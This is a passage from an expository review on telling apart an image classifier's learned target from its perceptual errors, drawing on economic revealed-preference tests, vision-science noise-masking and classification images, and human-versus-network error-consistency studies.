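Economists have a similar problem with people, whose choices reflect both what they want and what they noticed. One of their solutions is to assume that the chooser uses whatever it noticed sensibly, and then to check whether any set of values fits the choices. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show that this assumption has a single observable consequence, known as "no improving action switches". Let P(a, s) be the share of trials on which the picture shows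 s and the observer answers a, and let u(a, s) be the value of that outcome to the observer. Then for every answer a and every alternative b,

$$\sum_s P(a,s)\,\bigl[u(a,s) - u(b,s)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

In other words, changing all of the observer's "yes" answers to "no" should not have made it better off by its own values, and neither should changing all of its "no" answers to "yes". The observer can meet this condition however poorly it sees, as long as it knows how reliable its impressions are, for instance that seven in ten of the things that look a certain way to it are cats.

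Some behaviour does violate the inequalities. The working-paper version, Caplin and Martin (2011), contains an example that can be restated with cats. Out of 100 pictures, 80 show cats, and the observer answers "yes" to half of the cat pictures and half of the others. If every correct answer is worth the same, the observer should have changed every "no" to "yes", because 40 of the 50 pictures it answered "no" to show cats. It can't have been trying to get the answers wrong either, because then it should have changed every "yes" to "no". The working paper also reports experiments in which people made many mistakes but never violated the inequalities.

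The condition is weak, though. When the two classes are equally common and all correct answers are worth the same, Caplin and Martin show that any answers related to the truth satisfy it for either a target or its reverse. If the costs of mistakes are unknown, the inequalities only narrow them to a range. For a cat detector with hits of 84% and false alarms of 16%, a miss could be anything from about a fifth as bad as a false alarm to about five times as bad. At d′ = 4, the range widens to between 1/43 and 43 times as bad. Clearer pictures make the target easier to identify but the costs harder to estimate, because there are fewer mistakes to infer them from.

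A near-miss target can pass too. Suppose a network has learned "not a dog" and reads every picture perfectly, and an experimenter checks whether its answers are consistent with being a cat detector:

| Pictures in the test | Answered "yes" | Answered "no" | Consistent with a cat detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cats, 45 dogs, 5 foxes | 50 cats, 5 foxes | 45 dogs | Yes |
| 30 cats, 30 dogs, 40 foxes | 30 cats, 40 foxes | 30 dogs | Only if a miss is at least a third worse than a false alarm |

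In the first test, changing the "yes" answers to "no" would correct the answers for five foxes but make those for 50 cats wrong, so the network passes as a cat detector that can't tell foxes from cats. It also passes when the same animals are shown more sharply, because it gives the same answers at every level of quality. To catch it, the experimenter has to assume that sharper pictures would have let a real cat detector separate the foxes from the cats. The second test comes closer to catching it without that assumption, because it contains so many disputed images. But a failure there would be ambiguous, because the condition assumes that the observer knows how common each animal is, and a network trained on hardly any foxes may be using an out-of-date base rate.

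### Image networks and X-rays

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied tests of this kind to image networks. They used five well-known network designs and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. For each design they compared 20 networks trained for different lengths of time, from 10 passes through the training pictures to 200. The test pictures stayed the same, so the networks' skill varied rather than the quality of the evidence. Besides Caplin and Martin's condition, the networks had to satisfy a second one about learning, which gives each network's reading of the pictures a penalty that depends on its accuracy. No network should have done better, by its own values and after subtracting the penalty, with another network's reading.

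Every design passed the main version of the test, but that version let each of the 20 networks have its own values, which makes the answers much easier to fit. Every design also passed a stricter version that gave all 20 the same values, though the average margin was about a twentieth the size. The stricter result is more relevant here because it is what you would expect from networks that share a target and read pictures better as they train.

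The inequalities only limit the possible values, so they don't identify the shared target. With any finite number of networks, a region of values remains that explains the answers equally well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare the problem to fitting a line to data, since infinitely many lines go through a single point. Assigning a value of zero to every outcome also satisfies the inequalities, and this is Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent classifier.

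To get a single set of values, they chose the sparsest set that fits, roughly the one with the smallest total. For a network design called VGG16, this gave correct answers a value of 170.69 for trucks and 1.43 for ships, and they concluded that the network prioritises trucks about 100 times as much as ships. But the same design came out at 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships when training halved its step size every 30 passes instead of every 20. Such a small change in the training schedule is unlikely to have reversed the network's priorities. The values more likely reflect the rule for choosing one set from all those that fit.

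Their model also predicted accuracy quite well. They trained networks on pictures with 11 levels of added noise, and used the recovered values to predict other networks' accuracy at levels in between. The largest error for any class was 5.9 percentage points. However, each new level lay halfway between two they had already measured, so averaging the accuracies at those two levels might have worked just as well. Good predictions of this sort are weak evidence that the values describe anything real about the network.

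Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, avoid the problem of unknown values. They point out that a network's makers choose its training loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise, so an experimenter can treat this loss as the network's utility and change it. They worked with CheXNeXt, a network for detecting diseases in chest X-rays. Only 1.3% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. They trained the network under three class weights, with 400 runs for each.

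The network's outputs shifted with the weights in the way that Bayesian updating and loss minimisation predict. The results did not fit a second, more intuitive model, in which the network picks the way of reading X-rays that gives the lowest loss from a fixed set. Under that model, no network trained with different weights should have learned anything more useful for the task at hand. But training with a lower weight on pneumonia always led to lower losses, even when the loss was calculated with a higher weight on pneumonia. The results do fit a model in which learning carries a hidden penalty and the network learns more when the weights make it worthwhile.

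This makes it harder to separate values from perception by changing the penalties for mistakes. In the cat model, changing the penalties moves the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. In the X-ray network, it also changed how much the network learned from the pictures. We can know from the loss how heavily mistakes were penalized during training, but not what target the classifier learned. For instance, a cow classifier that has learned to detect grass can still achieve a low loss.

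People show a similar effect. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which participants saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned between a 5% and a 95% chance of a cash prize. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Converted with the usual formula, the pooled answers give a d′ of about 0.9 at the lowest reward and 1.4 at the highest, on the same kind of display. In other experiments, accuracy also rose with the reward when people counted balls or recognised shapes, but not when they judged the size of an angle, perhaps because they were already doing as well as they could. An experimenter who changes the payoffs should therefore measure d′ again.

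All of these tests also require knowing what each picture really showed. That is easy in a laboratory, but everyday records often contain the truth for only some decisions. If the owner of a wildlife camera checks only the pictures that the classifier labelled "cat", nobody finds out about the cats it missed. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and Caplin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Ashesh Rambachan on ways to deal with it.

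### Is there a fact about the target at all?

Some philosophers doubt that the question has an objective answer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this goal" predicts its behaviour. They argue that such a measurement only shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, and that a different model could fit equally well.

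One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other for finding cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering aimlessly. A classifier is in the same position when a set of pictures contains no disputed images. Another of their objections is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese right now. Likewise, "cat", "furry cat" and "cat or fox" all fit a classifier that has only seen furry cats and dogs, and whoever runs the test decides which to consider.

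Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They take the result as a sign that networks don't store goals in any recognisable form, though they admit that their classifier may have been the wrong kind for the job. Two artificial tasks are also a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion.

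For image classifiers, the argument about models seems right but less damaging than it sounds. The experimenter chooses the candidate targets and supplies the two assumptions about image quality, which don't come from the data. Once those choices are stated, though, "cat" and "cat or fox" lead to different predictions about the next clear photograph of a fox, and the classifier's answer to it doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

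## How does added noise separate a noisy observer from one using the wrong pattern?

Vision scientists have long worked on a narrower version of this problem. Some people notice a faint pattern only when it is much stronger than a perfect observer would need. Their visual systems may be adding noise, or they may be looking for slightly the wrong pattern. These faults can produce identical answers on clean images. Adding noise to the images distinguishes them, if the experimenter makes some assumptions about how the observer processes an image.

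### An observer with one stored pattern

The observer's task is to say whether a known pattern, the signal, is present in an image. Researchers usually assume that the observer compares each image with a single stored pattern, or template. It multiplies each pixel of the image by the matching pixel of the template, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above its criterion.

Let E be the energy of the signal, which is the sum of its squared pixel values, and let the template's own squared values add up to 1. The experimenter adds independent noise of variance σe² to every pixel. Then

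- the signal raises the total by ρ√E, where ρ is the match between the stored and the correct pattern (1 if they have the same shape, 0 if they have nothing in common),
- the added noise gives the total a variance of σe², and
- noise inside the observer adds a further variance of σi².

Sensitivity is the rise divided by the standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\rho\sqrt{E}}{\sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_i^2}}.$$

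Solving for E gives the threshold, the energy that the observer needs to reach a given sensitivity:

$$E = \frac{d'^2\,(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_i^2)}{\rho^2}.$$

For a d′ of 1, the thresholds of three observers are:

| Threshold energy | σe² = 0 | σe² = 1 | σe² = 4 | σe² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good observer (σi² = 1, ρ = 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Noisy observer (σi² = 4, ρ = 1) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
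| Wrong pattern (σi² = 1, ρ = 0.5) | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |

On clean images, the noisy observer and the one with the wrong pattern both need four times as much signal energy as the good observer. As the experimenter adds noise, the noisy observer's disadvantage shrinks because its own noise becomes a smaller share of the total. At an added noise variance of 9, it needs only 1.3 times as much energy as the good observer. The observer with the wrong pattern still needs four times the energy, because its template picks up only half of the signal's amplitude at every noise level.

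An observer with the wrong target still makes few errors when the signal is strong enough. With E = 64 and no added noise, its d′ is 4 and it gets about 2% of the answers wrong, as does an observer with the right target looking at the clearest cat pictures. So errors that become rarer as the evidence improves don't prove that the observer learned the right target.

The errors fade because an experiment with only the signal and blank images contains no disputed images. A disputed image is easy to construct. A template with ρ = 0.5 is the correct pattern times 0.5 plus some unrelated pattern times 0.87. An image that contains only the unrelated pattern raises the total by 0.87√E, compared with 0.5√E for the signal at the same energy, so it gets a firm "yes". For a cow detector, the unrelated pattern might be grass.

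### Estimating the two faults from two thresholds

In the template model, a plot of threshold energy against added noise is a straight line, so two measurements are enough to fix it. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, recommend measuring one threshold on a clean background and another in strong noise. They write the line as

$$E = D^*(N + N_{eq}),$$

where N is the added noise and Neq is the equivalent noise, the amount of noise in the image that would do as much harm as the observer's own. If E₀ is the threshold on a clean background,

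$$N_{eq} = \frac{E_0}{E - E_0}\,N, \qquad D^* = \frac{E - E_0}{N}.$$

In the template model, Neq is σi² and the slope D* is d′²/ρ². The first and last columns of the table give an equivalent noise of 4 and a slope of 1 for the noisy observer, and an equivalent noise of 1 and a slope of 4 for the observer with the wrong pattern. Efficiency is the slope of a perfect observer divided by the measured slope. In this model it equals ρ², which is 25% for the observer with the wrong pattern.

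Pelli and Farell applied the method to people identifying letters. Across a 600-fold range of letter sizes, the energy needed on a clean background varied by a factor of about 10,000. Efficiency varied only fivefold, so most of the change came from equivalent noise. This noise came from the randomness of light for small letters and from the visual cortex for large ones. Efficiency also stayed the same when viewing time rose from 60 milliseconds to four seconds. This suggests that a longer look doesn't change how well people use the information they get, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to vary evidence quality.

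The readers' efficiency was only about 10%, well below that of the table's observer with the wrong pattern, although they clearly knew the right alphabet. Low efficiency can come from looking for the wrong pattern or from using the right one poorly, and the slope doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The slope can also make a correct pattern look wrong. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, point out that the method relies on the added noise behaving like the observer's internal noise. Kiorpes, Tang and Movshon (1999), writing about amblyopia, or lazy eye, separate early noise, which adds to the noise in the image, from later limits that don't act additively. An observer with the correct template could have internal noise that grows with the noise in the image, so that σi² = 4 + 3σe². Its thresholds would be 4, 8,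 20 and 40, the same as those of the observer with the wrong pattern.

### Showing the same noisy image twice

Repeating images can separate these two observers. The experimenter saves each noisy image and shows it again later, pixel for pixel. The added noise is then the same both times, so any change of answer must come from inside the observer. If the observer says "yes" to half of a set of images that contain only noise, the chance that its two answers to an image agree is

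$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_i^2}\right).$$

At an added noise of 9, the observer with the wrong pattern agrees with itself on 86% of the images, while the observer with the correct template and growing noise agrees with itself on only 57%, barely above chance.

Burgess and Colborne used this approach in 1988, as Ahumada (2001) recounts in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. For each amount of internal noise, they calculated how often an observer should agree with itself and how often it should be right, then found the amount that fitted the observer's results on both.

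An observer that often guesses is also inconsistent, so consistency has to be interpreted together with accuracy. In *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, patients with schizophrenia and controls judged the tilt of 201 noisy striped patches, each shown twice. The patients answered less consistently (p = 0.02) but also less accurately. After a correction for accuracy, the preliminary evidence that they had more internal noise was only marginal (p = 0.07).

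Ahumada describes an observer, CS, whose errors can't be explained by internal noise alone. CS looked for a patch of broad stripes in noise over 5,900 trials and had a d′ of 1.40, whereas a perfect observer would have had 3.20. If CS had been using the right pattern, internal noise would have to account for 81% of the total variance. But CS gave the same answer twice to 72% of the repeated images without the patch and 76% of those with it, which implies that internal noise made up only 61% and 44% of the variance, respectively, too little to explain such poor performance. The same was true for narrower stripes, over another 8,000 trials.

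A single wrong template doesn't fit either, because the share of internal noise shouldn't then depend on whether the patch is there. Ahumada suggests that CS was unsure where the patch would appear. On this reading, CS was looking for the right pattern but checking several places, so the fault was perceptual.

### Recovering the pattern itself

With enough trials, an experimenter can estimate the template directly. Some images with no signal contain noise that happens to resemble the template, and the observer is more likely to answer "yes" to those. The experimenter averages the noise over the "yes" trials and subtracts the average noise over the "no" trials. Anything unrelated to the template cancels out, leaving an image proportional to the template. Vision scientists call this a classification image. The same subtraction works on trials with the signal, and the experimenter can combine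 the two results.

Errors are especially informative about an observer's template. If an observer answers "yes" to 16% of the images without a signal, the noise in an average false alarm contains about five times as much of the template as the noise in an average correct "no".

Ahumada used the method on a task in which the observer had to say whether two short lines were level or the right-hand one was a pixel higher. The left-hand line never moved, so a perfect observer would ignore it and check only the right-hand one's position. The classification image from 1,600 trials showed that the observer used both lines. Ahumada's explanation is that the observer couldn't be sure of either line's exact position, so had to compare them. The template was wrong for a perfect observer but sensible for one with that limitation.

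The method can also test a guess about the template. The experimenter runs the guessed template, without internal noise, on the same images that the observer judged. This gives three estimates of the observer's internal noise:

- how often the observer agrees with itself,
- how much worse it performs than the guessed template, and
- how often its answers match the template's, image by image.

A wrong guess at the observer's template can make the first two estimates agree if it happens to have the right efficiency. But its answers will match the observer's less often than they should, so the third estimate will be too high. Ahumada argues that only the correct template makes all three agree. Checking all three is a stricter test of a suspected target than any based on total error, though it assumes that the observer uses a template at all.

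CS's results show what can happen when that assumption fails. For the narrow stripes, trials with the patch produced a classification image that looked like the patch, but trials without it produced no visible image. An observer who checks many positions may say "yes" because of noise in a different place each time, so averaging the noise leaves no visible pattern. This is a serious limitation for cat pictures because a useful cat classifier has to recognise cats anywhere in the frame. A blank classification image therefore wouldn't show that the classifier had failed to learn what cats look like.

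### Networks without internal noise

An ordinary trained network has no internal noise when it classifies pictures, unless its makers built some in. It repeats its mistakes exactly, so a repeated-presentation test would show perfect agreement whatever its target. In the template model, setting the internal noise variance σi² to 0 also makes the threshold on a clean background zero. An observer with a poorly matched template can then detect even the faintest signal. The mismatch affects performance only once the experimenter adds noise.

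Real photographs complicate this because the backgrounds, lighting and animals vary between pictures. This variation acts much like noise on the total, so a network tested on photographs can have substantial equivalent noise without any internal randomness, and someone who interpreted this figure as internal noise would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

The randomness therefore has to come from fresh noise draws. For a template observer, let m be the distance between a clean picture's response and the criterion, positive if the response is on the right side. With fresh noise, the chance of error on that picture is

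$$\Phi(-m/\sigma_e).$$

At noise variances of 1, 4 and 9, a picture with m = 2 gets a wrong answer on 2%, 16% and 25% of the draws. For a picture with m = −2, the figures are 98%, 84% and 75%. Errors on the second picture become rarer as the noise grows but, as with the hairless cat, this doesn't show whether a wrong target or a consistent misreading causes them. A network may also handle such noise badly simply because it wasn't trained on it.

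Networks can classify far more noise images than a person would be willing to. A grey image 224 pixels on a side has 50,176 pixels, so the template has 50,176 weights. If the network classifies half of the noise images as "yes", estimating each weight to within about a third of its typical size would take roughly 700,000 images, which a network could classify fairly easily. The estimated template would still describe the network only if the network behaves like a single template.

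### Which sizes of detail the observer uses

Experimenters need far fewer trials to find out only which sizes of detail an observer relies on. Spatial frequency measures how fine a detail is, in cycles per image (the number of times light and dark alternate across the picture). In critical-band masking, experimenters add noise at one range of spatial frequencies at a time. If noise in one range ruins recognition, the observer was using details of that size.

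Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used this method to compare 14 people with 76 image networks. They converted 1,100 photographs of everyday things such as bears, clocks and trucks to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20%. They then added either no noise or noise at one of four strengths in one of seven spatial-frequency bands, each an octave (a doubling of frequency) wide. People sorted the pictures into 16 categories with no time limit, and the networks did the same task. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that cut accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to each observer's sensitivity to noise across the bands.

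The people's curve peaked at about 40 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide at half its height. The networks' curves were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide, so noise that was too coarse or too fine to affect people still impaired the networks' performance.

The human figure is rough, though, because it comes from the averaged data and the fitted curve is close to zero in all but two of the seven bands. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, give or take 0.54. *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with seven people, found a width of about 1.5 octaves. The networks' bands in the 2023 study were about 1.5 to 4 times as wide as that. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) tested 18 networks on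 a task with 1,000 categories and found bands averaging about two octaves, not much wider than the human one.

Yancy and colleagues also varied the size of the pictures, from 3 to 12 degrees of visual angle. The width of the band stayed about the same, but with larger pictures, people relied on details that were finer relative to the picture. Enlarging a picture to improve the evidence may therefore change which pattern a person uses, as well as how clearly they see it.

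In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) scanned people's brains while they looked at noisy pictures, then tried to identify each picture from the activity in successive visual areas. Noise interfered with this over a band about two octaves wide in every area, but later areas tolerated stronger noise. The researchers propose that the first visual area of the cortex sets people's narrow band and later areas progressively clean up the signal. If so, the choice of pattern and the handling of noise happen partly at different stages, as they do in the template model.

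### Is a wider band a fault?

The networks' bands differ from the human one, but this doesn't show that the networks use the wrong pattern, because the human band isn't the correct one either. Peiris and colleagues tested this by measuring the bands of five ideal observers, programs designed to make the best possible use of the information in the images. These relied most on the coarsest details and steadily less on finer ones. By that standard, both people and networks ignore useful information. A wide band also needn't mean poor performance in noise. In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) found that many newer models outperformed people under this kind of noise.

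In ordinary white noise, which affects all sizes of detail equally, the networks' efficiency was about 0.00007, meaning they needed roughly 14,000 times as much signal energy as an ideal observer. If they were template observers, ρ would be less than 0.01. The efficiency figure depends heavily on what the ideal observer knows. Experimenters can give it every possible signal when the signals are letters on a screen, but not when they are photographs of cats.

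Adversarial attacks are changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, that are computed to make a network fail. Among networks trained to resist these attacks, the more robust ones had wider bands. Band width and two other properties of the curve together explained 66% of the differences in robustness. The correlation runs against a suggestion by Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust, including to such attacks.

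Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Among networks trained to imitate activity in human visual areas and their controls, those that relied more on the human band were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The team then trained other networks to favour that band by scrambling the details outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. These networks relied more on the human band but became less robust, especially with the heavier scrambling. Favouring coarse details improved robustness slightly.

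Shao and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network where to look for information but not what to extract from it. The band is a limited clue to the learned target for the same reason. A cat detector and a dog detector could rely on the same sizes of detail, and critical-band masking would then give the same curve for both.

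## Do people and networks make the same errors as images get worse?

Another way to interpret a network's errors is to compare them with those of observers whose target is already known, usually people. People's target is close to the intended one, since people chose the categories and labelled the training pictures. If most people can still name the object in a degraded picture, the picture contains enough evidence to name it, so lost detail can't explain why a network gets it wrong.

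Neither point holds exactly. When people fail, some evidence may remain that only a network can use, and people also misread clear pictures. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), people saw undistorted colour photographs for a fifth of a second. They labelled 77.5% of the cats "cat" and 11.7% "dog", perhaps because some of the animals were small and in the background. These errors don't show that the participants had the wrong idea of a cat.

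### The first comparisons

The earliest careful comparisons date from 2017, soon after networks overtook people on clear photographs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, a leading network had an error rate of 3.57%, compared with 5.1% for people. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the observer's top five guesses.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested whether this lead held under blur and noise. They recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, and dropped one who scored 8% on clear pictures. The other 14 averaged 93%. Three networks did the same task after some retraining on the ten breeds. People and networks did about equally well on clear pictures, but people did far better on distorted ones, even when the networks had been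 trained on the same kind of distortion. People did better with noise than with blur, while the networks did the reverse.

Dodge and Karam then compared which breeds each observer confused with which, and found little correlation between people and networks. They warn that the figures for mild distortion are unreliable because people made few mistakes on those images. With strong distortion, networks that had not been trained on distorted images put most pictures into one or two breeds.

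Their procedure makes it hard to find wrong targets in the results. To save time, every observer saw the most distorted version of each picture first and moved on to a milder one only after a wrong answer. A right answer counted as right for all the milder versions. This assumes that errors never increase as the image gets clearer, so the procedure could not detect an increase, such as the one that occurs on disputed images. It also rewards lucky guesses. Someone who guessed blindly among the ten breeds would score 10% at the strongest of five distortion levels and 41% at the mildest. The networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison with people is still fair.

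*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) reports a second experiment, in which eight people saw pictures of easily distinguished animals, such as flamingos and llamas, for a tenth of a second. People still did much better than networks trained on clear pictures. Networks trained on distorted pictures came close to people in accuracy, except at the strongest distortions, and the way they confused the animals was more like the way people did.

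Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, and tested three networks from 2012 to 2015. They lowered the contrast, added noise, or applied eidolon distortions, which scramble a picture so that it looks somewhat like something seen from the corner of the eye. The noise had the most dramatic effect:

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with mild noise (width 0.1) | Answers with strong noise (width 0.35) |
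|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | spread across the categories |
| VGG16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 63% "dog" |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 86% "bottle" |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 92% "bottle" |

People were also much more accurate than the networks on eidolon distortions. At a medium strength they got 75.3% right, compared with an average of 38.3% for the networks. Hardly anyone has practised on these distortions, so familiarity is a less likely explanation for people's advantage here than it is for fog, snow and grainy photographs, which people have seen often.

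A difference in accuracy can make two observers look more different than they are, because an observer who makes more errors usually confuses more things. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added less noise to the networks' images than to the people's, so that both had the same accuracy, and compared their confusions at three levels of difficulty. People and networks made similar confusions at the easiest level, with 80.5% correct, but very different ones at 45.6% and 16.8%. Lower contrast also made their confusions less similar.

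Most of the networks' additional errors disappear when the noise is removed, so the simple reading of the test classifies them as perceptual errors. An experimenter who looked only at bottles might disagree, because with very strong noise AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled practically every picture "bottle" and so got the real bottles right. Removing the noise could then only increase their error rate on bottles, as it does on disputed images. The false alarms on pictures from the other 15 categories reveal this bias towards "bottle", so the protocol estimates sensitivity from both hits and false alarms.

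The favourite category differed between networks and between distortions. It didn't match the most common categories in the training pictures, so the networks weren't just defaulting to those. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network might treat the noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front.

### Counting shared errors

Confusion tables show which categories an observer mixes up, but not whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, which they call error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

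$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

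Suppose a person and a network each label 100 degraded pictures, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pictures, the 60 that both got right and the 10 that both got wrong. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of them, so κ = (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.21. Without the correction for chance, the agreement would look much stronger. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong.

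κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. That doesn't matter for a detector that only answers "cat" or "not cat", but it hides a lot when there are 16 categories.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied κ to data from ten people and a set of networks trained on ImageNet. One experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The κ between the two networks was 0.711. Agreement between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings, but somewhat higher on silhouettes.

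The pictures with conflicting shapes and textures make perceptual mistakes hard to identify, because an observer that labels objects by their texture will give the "wrong" answer to many of them however well it perceives them. Ordinary photographs whose quality is gradually reduced are more useful, and a larger experiment soon provided them.

### From 52 networks to error bars

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people over 85,120 trials and compared them with 52 networks. They used 17 sets of altered pictures, 12 of which had graded levels of a distortion such as blur, noise or low contrast. Several people saw the same pictures, so individual errors could be compared.

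By then the best networks had caught up with people, matching or beating them on most of the 17 sets, although people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with a longer look. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Training sets ranged from about one million to one billion pictures, and standard designs with enough data outperformed a more advanced design with less. The more strongly a network was trained to resist adversarial attacks, the worse it coped with random distortions.

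But the networks still made different errors from people, while most made similar errors to one another, even when their training was quite different. More training data often raised their agreement with people, but not on every set of images, so accuracy improved faster than agreement. A network can evidently learn to classify degraded images well without misclassifying the same ones as people do.

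It is less clear which networks are the most human-like. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers had been publishing κ without confidence intervals. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the original trials with replacement and recalculating κ each time. In simulations with 400 pictures, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in the 2021 results.

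When Klein and colleagues applied this method to those results, they still found a gap between people and networks, but most differences among the networks disappeared because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, where any of the top ten apart from the leader could have been second.

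They also give κ a more intuitive meaning. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and the second copies whether the first was right or wrong on some share of the pictures and is right or wrong independently on the rest. κ then equals the share copied. A κ of 0.33 between two people is what you would get if one copied whether the other was right or wrong on a third of the pictures.

This reading does not hold when the accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 60% of some occluded pictures right and a network gets 95%. Even if the person also missed every picture that the network missed, κ would be only 0.15. κ can therefore be low largely because one observer is more accurate than the other. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing pictures that people get right about half of the time, because κ then equals the share of copied outcomes whatever the network's accuracy. In practice, they recommend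 at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

κ is exactly 0 whenever one observer gets everything right, whatever the other observer answers. This seriously limits a test that varies image quality, because people are almost perfectly accurate on the clearest images, where errors from a wrong learned target are easiest to see. κ is most informative at intermediate quality, where ordinary misreadings are still common.

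### Distortions that networks haven't seen

Networks trained on pictures from the web may have done well in 2021 because they had already seen blur, noise and compression. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that would be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from 16 categories, and tested 58 networks. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials in total. Each person had two and a half seconds to look at a picture, much longer than in 2021.

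Li and colleagues compared the best of 19 people with the best of 58 networks on each distortion. People and the best networks did about equally well when the distortion broke a picture into tiles, shifted strips or lines, although people beat every network on the strongest version of the lines. The best networks were far ahead when objects covered part of the picture or the brightness changed from square to square. Choosing from more networks than people favours the networks a little, but it probably can't explain such large gaps.

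Similar accuracy again didn't mean similar errors. κ between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 depending on the network, about the same as for older networks on older distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the new networks have become better than people without becoming more like them. The top of this range can't be compared with the average agreement between people on the pictures with conflicting textures, which was lower, because the pictures were different. The individual values are also uncertain, since the trials work out at 600 per person, and κ could not have been high where the networks were much more accurate than people.

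Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to answer correctly. They took one large network and trained it further on more than 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions, then tested it on new ones:

| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
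| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | shifts horizontal strips and separates the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | pastes pieces of other pictures on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |
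| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Extra training is a useful check for any experiment on degraded pictures, because it sets an upper limit on how much information the distortion destroyed. Before the extra training, the network failed on about three quarters of the pictures with stickers. Afterwards it got 43 percentage points more of them right, so at least that many of its original errors can't have come from information loss. The 33% it still got wrong may be impossible to answer, or the network may just have needed more training.

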